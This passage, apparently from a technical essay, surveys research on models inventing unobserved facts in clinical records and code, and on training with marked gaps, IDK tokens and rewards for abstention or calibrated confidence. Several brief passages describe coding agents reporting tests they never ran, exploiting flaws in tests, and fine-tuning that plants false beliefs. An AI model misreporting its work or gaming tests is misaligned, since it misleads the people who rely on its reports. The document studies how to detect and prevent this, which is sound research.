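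As with the potassium line, the model can learn the sentence from people who had done the work. But here the missing result doesn't exist until somebody runs the tests, and the agent can do that itself, often in seconds. When the tests are this quick to run, the agent has no reason to guess or to leave a gap for somebody else to fill.

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) studied a related fault, code that comes with false claims about what it does. They gave 17 open models 270 programming requests, most of which were impossible to fulfill as written, for example because they named a software package that didn't exist. The models hallucinated in 54% of their responses and correctly refused in 31%. Two thirds of the hallucinations had no caveat.

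In 43% of the hallucinations, the code would compile and run, and only the comments or explanation were false. A programmer who tries such code may see it work and believe the false claim. For example, one request was for a program that counts the distinct items in a stream exactly, using a fixed amount of memory no matter how many there are. This is impossible, but a program described as doing it could easily pass a short test.

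The models could have refused more often with little loss, since only one of their 1,547 responses to similar but possible requests was a wrongful refusal. Asking for the code as routine work instead of as a question raised the hallucination rate by 21 percentage points. This is a concern for coding agents, because most of the requests they receive are routine work.

Larger models were much better at recognizing impossible tasks, and the hallucination rate on these fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest. For packages and features that didn't exist, it fell only from 88% to 61%. A model can't work out by reasoning whether a package exists, but as with the tests, an agent can check, in this case by looking in the package registry if it has internet access.

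Dasu and colleagues asked for code, not reports of tests, so their figures don't show how often agents claim to have run tests they didn't run. That would be easier to measure than invented examinations in clinical notes, because the software can log every command. A program can check the log for each test, search or experiment the agent reports. If the log has no matching command, the agent made the report up, unless somebody else did the work.

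The log has to show that the agent ran all the tests on the final version of the code. If the agent changed the code after running the tests and then reported that they passed, the result is real but out of date. If it ran only 10 of the 42 tests, the result is incomplete. Even a genuine pass may mean little if the agent exploited a flaw in the tests, a behavior that another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, was built to detect.

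Claims to have found nothing need the same check. A model can write "I searched the literature and found no reports of this side effect" without a search as easily as it can write "no masses found" without an examination. If there was a search, the report should give the query and the database, because a different query might have found something.

Sometimes the agent can't do the work because it lacks access or the experiment takes a month. It should then say "I did not run the tests", which it can confirm from its own log. It can also include the command to run, so the programmer can fill the gap in one step.

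## Changing training documents to mark what the model cannot know

Prompts and schemas change what a model writes in one product. Developers can also change the documents it learns from. An ordinary discharge summary trains a model to write a potassium value whether or not it has one, but an edited summary can train it to mark the value as unknown when it doesn't have one.

Most methods follow roughly the same procedure:

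1. Decide what the model will have as input in use, such as the ward notes.
2. Pair each finished training document with the same kind of input.
3. Find the spans, or stretches of text, that the input doesn't support.
4. Treat those spans differently from the rest of the document.

Whether a detail is unsupported depends on the input. If the software will fetch laboratory results, the training input should include them too, and the model can learn to copy the potassium value. If the model will see only the ward notes, the same value is unsupported. General facts, such as the normal range for potassium, need no support from the input because the model can learn them.

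People or another model can find the spans by comparing each sentence with the input. Probes of a model's internal state could also supply labels, but they would probably miss many unobserved values.

### Four ways to treat one sentence

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge summaries from ward notes. One of the hospital's old summaries includes the line, "Furosemide restarted on day 3; potassium 3.9 mmol/L on discharge." The ward notes record the furosemide but not the potassium, which the doctor read on another screen.

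| Treatment | What the model trains on | What it learns to do without a result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the span | "Furosemide restarted on day 3." | leave out the potassium |
| Exclude the span from the loss | the original sentence, with no loss for "3.9 mmol/L" | nothing new |
| Replace the span with a marked gap | "Furosemide restarted on day 3; potassium on discharge [no result in the notes provided]." | mark the gap |
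| Tag the whole document | the original sentence, with "contains unsupported details" in front of the input | write a number under this tag |

Deleting the span prevents a fabrication but hides that a result is missing. The editor also has to find any later text that relied on the value, such as "low potassium resolved".

To exclude a span from the loss, the training software multiplies the loss on each token by 0 or 1:

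loss = −Σₜ mₜ ln p(xₜ | input, earlier text)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 for the tokens in "3.9 mmol/L" and 1 elsewhere. Training no longer makes 3.9 more probable, but it doesn't teach the model what to write instead. The model still learns to write "potassium", and its pretraining makes a number likely to come next. The 3.9 also stays in the context while the model learns to predict the rest of the summary, so the model still learns which conclusions follow from a normal result.

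A marked gap gives the model something to write instead, and training on it makes gaps more probable wherever the notes lack a result.

Tagging leaves the summaries unchanged. The well-supported ones get a different tag, such as "fully supported", and the software always supplies that tag when people use the model. The model's handling of a missing potassium result then depends on the well-supported summaries it was trained on. If they don't mention missing results, the model won't mention them either.

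### Skipping examples or tagging them

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, read 300 headlines from a standard dataset for training models to write news headlines. They found that 35% contained facts missing from the text the model would see. One headline gave Thursday as the day a Microsoft upgrade would be available to businesses, although the text didn't mention a day. A model that learns to predict "Thursday" here will make up days for other headlines.

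Headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. Loss truncation uses this difference by training a model on everything for a while, then skipping the examples with the highest loss, which were 60% of the examples in this experiment. Kang and Hashimoto also kept only the most probable tenth of the model's outputs. Crowd workers rated these headlines 3.79 for factuality on average, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines and 3.51 for an ordinary model that searched for its most probable headline. The scores don't show how much of the gain came from the training and how much from choosing among the outputs.

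In a medical record, high loss doesn't reliably show that a statement lacks support. If a model gives "no masses found" a probability of 97%, the loss is only 0.03, so loss truncation is unlikely to skip the phrase even when nothing supports it. But it might skip a well-supported summary because the wording is unusual.

Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, kept all the data and tagged it. The task was to write a sentence about a person from a table of facts, using a data set in which 62% of the human-written sentences contain something the table doesn't. To measure how much of a sentence the table doesn't support, Filippova compared two models, only one of which could see the table. If the table lists a birth month, the model with the table puts most of its probability on that month, while the other model spreads it over all twelve. If a word has no support in the table, the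 model with the table often gives it a lower probability than the other model does, because it favors words related to the table. A sentence's score is the share of its tokens that the model with the table predicted incorrectly and the other model gave a higher probability.

Filippova divided the examples into five groups by score, gave each group a tag, and used the cleanest group's tag when testing. Human raters judged 66% of the resulting sentences faithful to the table, compared with 51% for the same model without tags, and the sentences covered just as many table entries. A simpler score based on shared words raised faithfulness to 76%, with slightly lower coverage. Training on only the cleanest fifth of the data worked less well, because the model left out more of what was in the table.

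One tag for a whole text cannot show which details are unsupported when a sentence mixes them with supported ones, as the furosemide sentence does. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) therefore moved the control from whole texts to single words.

### Rewriting hospital summaries

In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), Griffin Adams, Shing and colleagues tried several of these treatments on the same hospital records. Their models summarized each admission from all the notes written before discharge. Those notes contained only about 60% of the diagnoses, drugs, tests and other medical terms in the doctors' own summaries, and 59% of the sentences in those summaries failed an automatic check of whether the notes supported them.

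The researchers didn't want to discard that much, so they trained a second model to rewrite unsupported sentences. They took sentences that passed the test, swapped in plausible wrong details, and trained the model to recover the originals using the notes. It then rewrote about 595,000 sentences. The table shows how summarizers did after training on each version of the data. "Unsupported" is the share of medical terms in their output that the notes didn't contain, and "covered" is the share of supported terms from the doctor's summary that the summarizers included.

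| Training data | Unsupported | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Original summaries | 36.8% | 48.2% |
| Tags for the level of support | 36.5% | 49.0% |
| Loss truncation | 36.3% | 47.4% |
| Unsupported terms excluded from the loss | 33.8% | 47.7% |
| Poorly supported summaries removed | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten | 3.8% | 54.0% |

Tags and loss truncation made almost no difference here. This is probably because both pick out the cleaner part of the data, and Griffin Adams (2024) reports in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* that almost every summary contained something unsupported. Excluding terms from the loss had a small effect, as the furosemide example would suggest, since the model still learns to write the words leading up to a missing detail.

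Rewriting did far better, but the 3.8% figure probably makes it look better than it is, because a similar check of medical terms was used to help choose which sentences to rewrite. That check can miss errors. In the paper's main example, rewriting turns a sentence about a woman's cough medicine into one saying she was on BiPAP, a form of breathing support, when she reached the ward. The term "BiPAP" appears in the notes, but they record that she had come off it before the transfer. One clinician rated ten summaries from each of three systems. A version of the rewriting method scored 3.5 out of 5 for consistency with the notes, compared with 1.5 for training on the originals. It scored lower for coherence, at 2.7 compared with 3.5.

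None of these versions contained marked gaps. The rewriting model replaced missing details with details it could find, so the summarizers learned to avoid missing details rather than mark them as missing.

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, showed that a little editing by hand can help. Two senior medical students checked 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients against one section of the hospital notes. They labeled 286 hallucinations, mostly unsupported details, and the researchers removed or replaced them. The doctors may still have been right, because they may have known things that were in other notes or that nobody wrote down.

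Llama 2 70B made 2.60 hallucinations per summary when fine-tuned on the 100 original summaries and 1.55 when fine-tuned on the edited ones, without leaving out more key facts. One version trained on the originals wrote that a patient should increase a diabetes drug to 1,000 mg twice a day, which had no basis in the notes. Training on the edited summaries reduced invented medical conditions from 16 to 7, but unsupported words such as "mild" only from 11 to 10. The test was small, with 20 summaries for each version.

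GPT-4, a stronger model, gained less. It made 14 hallucinations in 20 summaries with five original summaries in its prompt, 8 with five edited summaries, and 9 with no examples, so avoiding unedited examples mattered more than adding edited ones. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) found the same problem when fine-tuning a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Training on clinicians' unedited summaries nearly doubled its hallucinations, and invented procedures rose from 2 to 11.

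### A token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, left the text alone and changed what the model should predict. They added a token meaning "I don't know" (IDK) to the vocabulary of existing models and continued pretraining on about a billion tokens of ordinary text. When a model's top choice for the next token is wrong, part of the target moves from the correct token to the IDK token. That part is

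λ = ½ × (1 − p(correct) / p(top))

where p(correct) is the model's probability for the correct token and p(top) is its probability for its top choice. If the top choice is right, λ is zero, and an extra penalty discourages the IDK token.

Suppose the doctor wrote a potassium of 3.7. The model gives 3.7 a probability of 6% and its top choice, 4.1, a probability of 8%. Then λ is ½ × (1 − 0.06/0.08), or 12.5%, so the training target is 87.5% for 3.7 and 12.5% for IDK. If the doctor instead wrote 3.1, which the model gives a probability of 1%, the IDK share rises to about 44%. For patients whose potassium follows the bell curve used earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the IDK share averages about 15%. That is nearly twice the probability of the most likely number, so a model trained this way might well output the IDK token on the potassium line.

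If 97% of similar notes report no masses on examination, the model's top choice is nearly always right, so the training discourages the IDK token even though the model cannot know what this examination found. The model can also predict IDK where no fact is missing, because it often fails to guess which of several good words a writer chose. Cohen and colleagues expected this to happen so often in longer texts that they ignored the token when they tested summarization. The method marks what a particular model tends to get wrong, which overlaps only partly with what no model could know.

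IDK-tuning greatly reduced wrong answers on questions with published answers. Mistral 7B, the largest model, originally answered every question in the PopQA test, getting 35.5% right and 64.5% wrong. After IDK-tuning, it answered about a quarter of the questions, getting 20.5% of the total right and about 6% wrong. On TriviaQA, wrong answers fell from 48% to about 20% with no loss of correct ones. Semantic entropy, which needs several runs but no training, did nearly as well on TriviaQA. After IDK-tuning, the two smallest models lost much of their ability to predict text.

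*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found that IDK-tuning makes it easier to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer will be correct. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, also uses IDK labels in training, but assigns them to questions that nobody can answer reliably from public information. These labels are closer to what a record needs because they don't depend on one model's mistakes.

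### What the model learns from unfamiliar questions

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Katie Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) explains why a few marked examples can change how a model handles many other questions. When a training question asks for a fact the model lacks, the model can't easily learn the answer from the question, but it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The researchers call this a "blind guess" and suggest that the model falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

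They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were B half the time and C the other half. The fine-tuned model still tended to choose the right letter on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar ones it moved towards an even split between B and C.

One experiment compared models trained on three sets of trivia questions and answers. The first set had the correct answer to every question, and the model trained on it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The second replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and that model abstained more as questions became less familiar. The third had the same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random, and that model abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The number of gaps in the training data therefore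 matters less than whether they are in the right places, so a hospital that blanked out random values would get a model that leaves gaps at random.

*R-Tuning*, by Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), applies the idea to all kinds of questions. The model first answers every training question. Each training text then gives the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. In 10 of 12 comparisons on single tasks, the resulting models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than that of models given ordinary fine-tuning.

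*R-Tuning* sorts training examples by whether the model answers them correctly, which can teach unwarranted certainty when the examples are records. Suppose the model predicts "normal" for every patient's heart sounds and is right for 95% of them. *R-Tuning* would then add "I am sure" to 95% of these lines, training the model to express certainty about findings that are missing from its input. Labels for a record should depend on whether the input contains the observation, not on whether the model predicts it correctly.

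*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) found that an IDK ("I don't know") token works better after an answer than before it or in its place, apparently because the model can judge its answer better once it has written most of that answer. That placement works for a quiz, but in a chart the invented value would come first and might remain after somebody removed the token. The software could let the model write a draft value, then replace both the value and the token with a gap before anyone sees them.

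Zhang and colleagues call the ability to decline a "meta-skill" that carries over to other tasks, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites later work in which abstention training generalized poorly between subjects. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a model trained to decline trivia questions will also leave unknown facts blank in discharge summaries.

### Masking wrong answers and correcting false ones

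Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, applied the loss more selectively. In their training texts, a model answers a trivia question, answers a related question as a check, and then answers the original question again. If its two answers to the original question agree, it gives that answer, and otherwise it abstains. The researchers excluded the wrong answers in these texts from the loss but left them visible, so that the model could learn to check them without learning to repeat them.

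Masking the wrong answers unexpectedly raised Gemma 2 9B's rate of wrong answers from 6.6% to 9.7%, while its rate of correct answers rose from 70.5% to 74.3%. Both rates also rose for Gemma 2 2B and two Qwen2.5 models, whereas two Llama models gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Masking seems mostly to have made the Gemma and Qwen models answer more often. More correct answers may justify more wrong ones for trivia, but not for a laboratory value. Like semantic entropy, the check also fails to flag a model that always writes "no masses found", because the model's answers all agree.

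*PretrainRL*, by Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), finds a model's most probable wrong answers during continued pretraining, then lowers their probability and raises that of the correct answer. For example, if a thousand times as many documents mention brand A's red shoes as brand B's blue ones, a model may give red as the color of brand B's shoes. The method raised the base model Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PopQA from 13% to 38%, while continued pretraining alone raised it to 30%.

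Liu, Lv and colleagues object that training a model to say "I don't know" only hides its hallucinations. That criticism is fair when the model could learn the fact, but for an unobserved value there is no correct answer for training to strengthen.

### Wrong labels and missing pairs

Suppose a developer edits 1,000 summaries that each state a potassium result, and only half have that result in the input. The labeling software misses 10% of the unsupported values and wrongly flags 4% of the supported ones. After editing, 50 of the 500 summaries whose input lacks the result still contain a number, and 20 of the 500 whose input includes it contain a gap. A model that matches these frequencies will invent a number in 10% of the cases where the input lacks the result, and leave a gap in 4% of the cases where the input includes it.

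If the software always picks the most probable entry, random errors like these could disappear, because the gap has a probability of 90% in one case and the right number has a probability of 96% in the other. Systematic errors would remain. For example, if the labeler always accepts a potassium value from admission as support for a discharge value, the model will learn to invent a discharge value whenever it sees an admission value.

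Labeling is difficult even for people. The two students in the study by Hegselmann and colleagues agreed on only about 54% of the hallucinations in the doctors' summaries, and the labeling took each of them 30 hours, plus six hours to settle disagreements. GPT-4 found about a fifth of the hallucinations the students had labeled, and most of the text it flagged was not among them. Newer models are probably better, but a developer would still need to measure their errors on the kind of record being labeled.

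An easier method is to start with a summary whose potassium value is in the input, then delete that result from a copy of the input. The target text includes the number for the original and leaves a gap for the copy. The developer then knows both labels without asking a judge, as long as every mention of the result is deleted from the copy, including "K 3.9" in a nurse's note. Because the two inputs differ only in whether they include the result, the model can't do well on both by always writing a number or always leaving a gap.

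A model trained on only the unanswerable half of each pair may learn to abstain every time. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes this risk for a set of 36,480 unanswerable mathematics problems, some of which lack key information. For a comparison model, the researchers replaced the bare answer "I don't know" with reasoning that leads to it and added answerable problems with the same prompt. As a similar precaution, *K2-Horizon* keeps examples of both correct answers and justified abstentions.

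### The cost of too many gaps

Training a model to abstain on every question it previously got wrong can remove many correct answers. When Altinisik and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-3B, wrong answers fell from 40.5% to 5.7% of questions, but correct answers also fell, from 55.5% to 33.5%. The equivalent error in a chart would be leaving a gap when the result is in the notes.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) removes claims from training answers if the base model doesn't recall them, even when they are true. For example, when asked for dark matter's share of the universe's matter, the base model gave 27% all ten times. That is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined, so the rewriting software deleted the correct figure from the answer. Using the same test on a discharge summary would be a mistake, because a base model can't recall any patient's potassium level, and the test could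 delete values that the model should learn to copy from the notes.

A less obvious drawback is that the model could learn less about typical values. If a developer replaced every unsupported potassium value with a gap, the model could copy most of the remaining numbers from the input, and copying 3.9 doesn't require knowing that 3.9 is common after treatment. The model might become worse at estimating a missing result when a doctor asks, making realistic test data, or noticing that a temperature of 13.7 °C must be wrong.

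The developer could preserve this knowledge by training the model on both versions of the summary, with the original tagged "written with access to all results" and the edited one tagged "written from the notes provided". Software for real charts would always use the second tag, while a lecturer who wants an invented case could use the first. Tags did little in the hospital experiment by Griffin Adams and colleagues, but even the cleanest group of summaries in that experiment was full of unsupported details. The edited summaries here would have gaps where those details would otherwise appear.

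Too many gaps could also give a model false beliefs about hospitals. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents consistent with a false claim, such as that cakes usually bake at 450 °F. The model then used such claims in other tasks. The tests included writing code for a smart oven. Thousands of summaries containing "[potassium not measured]" might similarly teach a model that hospitals seldom measure potassium. A gap worded to describe only the notes avoids this because it is true of each training example.

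Slocum and colleagues also put a tag in front of each invented document, excluded the tag from the loss, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these steps, the model mentioned the false fact when answering unrelated questions. Similar steps might keep a model from putting bracketed gaps in short stories.

### Marking a whole pretraining corpus

Fine-tuning on edited summaries has to overcome habits from pretraining, so it would be useful to know what happens if a model sees marked gaps during pretraining. Marking those gaps is harder because a web page has no separate input to check a sentence against, only the text before it. That text doesn't support almost any fact where it first appears, including the capital of Australia. The labeler would have to separate facts the model should learn from values it could never know in use.

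Knowing how many times a fact appears would help the labeler, but not enough. An obscure river's length may appear on only one page and still be worth learning, while one patient's potassium level may appear in five copied notes. To count appearances, the labeler would also have to read the entire corpus, which for a current model means trillions of tokens.

There seems to be no published test of marking unobserved values at this scale. Cohen and colleagues used about a billion tokens, started from pretrained models, and left training from scratch to future work. The nearest experiment in scale may be *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), which trained models from scratch on text with the names of people, places and events replaced by placeholders, so that the models would rely on the text they are given instead of memorizing facts about the things named. This method replaces names but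 doesn't mark unobserved values, such as the potassium result in a patient's discharge summary.

Researchers could first run a smaller test, in which they continue pretraining one copy of a base model on pairs of hospital summaries, with and without each result in the input, and another copy on the same summaries unedited. They could then measure how often each model invents a value, how often it leaves a gap when the result is in the notes, and how well it estimates typical values when asked.

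## Rewarding abstention and stated confidence

Training on edited summaries teaches a model to imitate documents with gaps in the right places. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Whether the model learns to leave a gap on the potassium line depends on how the grader scores gaps.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

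Most graders give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response to such a grader, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Every question has some answer that earns the point, and the number of possible answers is finite, so at least one must have a probability above zero of being correct. Giving that answer has an expected score above zero, while abstaining always scores zero. For example, if "4.1 mmol/L" has a 12% chance of being right, it scores 0.12 on average.

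Developers also use such scores to compare finished models. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used evaluations, of which only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors earns 5 or 6.

They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

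### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an *open rubric*, which means telling the model how the grader will score its answer. For example, the prompt might specify 75% credit for abstaining. When the two OpenAI models were told instead that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini stopped declining questions and overtook o4-mini, by 21.8% to 20.2%.

The researchers then tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. Four leading models of the time answered the SimpleQA questions with and without a consistency check. In the check, the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows average scores per question, without the check and then with it:

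| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Rubric with no penalty | Rubric with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without a rubric, the check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but it also removed some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a rubric, the check improved every score.

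The gains in the middle column come from a different check. That rubric included an instruction never to abstain, so the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers. At a penalty of 1, this check would have raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 even if the prompt had not mentioned the penalty. Much of the gain therefore comes from the penalty itself. Stating the penalty also helped: without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the prompt mentioned it and 0.05 when the prompt didn't.

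At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that more than a tenth of a model's answers were wrong, although the rubric made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence. A hospital that writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" in its prompt could also find that more than a tenth of the answers it gets are wrong.

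### A three-way reward

Developers can build the penalty into training instead. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They use a common training method called GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times and the software compares the answers with each other:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

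Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose eight runs on the potassium line produce four wrong numbers and four gaps. A right-or-wrong grader gives all eight the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With the three-way reward, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each gap gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong number gets −1. If the result is in the notes and most runs copy it correctly, the rewards for gaps fall below the average and gaps become less probable.

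Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on questions that came with retrieved documents. They also tried rewarding or penalizing abstention by half a point:

| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Three-way, −0.5 for abstaining | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| Three-way, 0 for abstaining | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
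| Three-way, +0.5 for abstaining | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention. Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gives the largest difference between right and wrong answers. But that comparison weights right and wrong answers equally. If wrong answers count three times as much, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 for abstaining scores higher.

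The reward for abstaining determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *a*, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. A reward of 0 sets the threshold at 50%, and a reward of 0.5 sets it at 75%. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, describes a method that derives the reward from the threshold. The user states a risk level *t* between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns 2*t* − 1. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

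### A reward for accurate confidence

A grader can also score the confidence that a model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a forecast was. A wrong answer earns −0.81 if the model claimed 90% confidence but only −0.01 if it claimed 10%.

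If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², which increases with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

But p² is never negative. An empty answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, whereas "4.1 mmol/L, 12% confident" earns 0.0144 on average. The advantage is small, but guessing earns more on average than leaving the answer empty, however little the model knows. The table compares the right-or-wrong and confidence rewards with the earlier scores for the potassium line. The confidence reward is calculated assuming the model states its true chance of being right.

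| Completion | Right-or-wrong | Three-way, penalty of 1 | Three-way, penalty of 19 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4.1 mmol/L" | 0.12 | −0.76 | −16.60 | 0.014 |
| "normal" | 0.90 | 0.80 | −1.00 | 0.81 |
| "[result not available]" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the three-way reward can favor a gap, and it favors one over "normal" only if the penalty is above 9.

Damani and colleagues found this preference for guessing in a small experiment. A model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw, or abstain by answering −1 with a confidence of 0. With the Brier reward, it kept guessing. It was right 34.4% of the time and stated its confidence accurately, with a calibration error of 0.02.

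When the researchers replaced the Brier score with a logarithmic one, the model abstained on nearly every task. They regard this as a failure, and it would be one in a quiz, but the same caution can be useful in a record. The logarithmic version makes answering worthwhile only when *p* is above about 65%, so it would favor leaving a gap over writing "4.1 mmol/L". Its drawback for records is that the threshold stays the same however harmful an error would be.

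In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had to work without all the evidence, as it does on the potassium line. On questions of the same kind, the trained model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%.

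On six other sets of questions, the calibration error averaged 0.21, much better than the 0.46 of the model with the right-or-wrong reward, but stated confidence still differed from actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points. Software could replace every value below 95% confidence with a marked gap, which should keep "4.1 mmol/L, 12% confident" out of the chart. But with errors of 21 points, it couldn't reliably distinguish an answer with a 95% chance of being correct from one with a 75% chance.

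### Training a model to follow a stated target

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained models to follow a confidence target in the prompt, much like an open rubric. During training, the target varied from question to question, and the penalty for an error was target/(1 − target), so a target of 90% meant a penalty of 9. One model could then follow a high target for laboratory results and a low one for minor details.

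An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues produced a model that ignored the target, a problem that He and colleagues traced to the standard deviation in the GRPO formula. In the earlier example of four wrong numbers and four gaps, a penalty of 1 (a 50% target) gives advantages of −1 for the wrong numbers and +1 for the gaps. A penalty of 9 (a 90% target) gives an average of −4.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5, so the advantages are still −1 and +1. The model therefore gets the same signal from both targets.

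To fix this, the researchers subtracted the average without dividing by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages −0.5 and +0.5 in one case and −4.5 and +4.5 in the other. Questions with high targets can then dominate training, because the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the target approaches 100%. So the researchers scaled down the rewards for high targets, a little more at each step of training. This doesn't change when answering is worthwhile, because it shrinks the rewards for right and wrong answers by the same factor.

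The resulting models responded to the target. Across eight sets of questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model declined about 19% of questions when the target was 10% and about 49% when it was 90%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

How closely the models met the target depended on the subject. For a larger Qwen3 model, the average shortfall was zero on school mathematics and less than 1 point on questions with supplied paragraphs, which resembled part of its training data. On a version of SimpleQA, the average shortfall was 37 points, the same as for a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. The target made the model decline more of these questions, but the answers it gave were hardly more accurate.

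For records, the result on supplied paragraphs is the more relevant one, because a model can check whether the notes contain a potassium value. He and colleagues also found that a model trained with the reward from Damani and colleagues stated its confidence only in steps of 10 points. A hospital couldn't use that model to apply a threshold of 95%, whereas it could put 95% in the prompt of a model trained to follow targets. (The training targets stopped at 90%, but on competition mathematics the model continued to respond sensibly up to 95%.)

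### Models that abstain too often

A common objection to rewarding abstention is that models learn to abstain too often. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the three-way reward made Qwen2.5-7B decline 83% of the questions in one test. Its share of right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

Rewarding abstention over wrong answers can create an "abstention trap". Early in training, a model fails many questions every time it tries, so most of the groups of attempts at the same question that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstentions get a positive advantage in all these groups, and the model may learn to abstain before it has learned to answer. In one run, a Llama model ended up declining every question, so all its rewards were equal and it couldn't learn anything more.

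Gao and colleagues instead reward abstention only when every answer in the group is wrong or an abstention. If even one is right, they penalize abstaining as heavily as a wrong answer. They also start by training on half the data with a right-or-wrong reward, so that the model keeps trying to answer. The table shows the results on the same test:

| Model and reward | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
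| Qwen2.5-7B, three-way | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, *KARL* | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, *KARL* | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

*KARL* more than doubled Qwen's right answers but also increased its wrong answers nearly fivefold. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, the Qwen model that declined 83% of the questions still scores higher. For Llama, *KARL* scores higher under that rule, but lower if wrong answers lose three times as many points. So a model that abstains too often for a quiz may abstain about as often as it should for a medical record.

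The *KARL* rule could also penalize a model for leaving unobserved values blank. Suppose a model completes the potassium line 16 times, drawing numbers from the bell curve used earlier. For more than half of the patients, at least one run will match the laboratory's result by luck. The rule would then treat the question as one the model can answer, and penalize any runs in the group that left the value blank.

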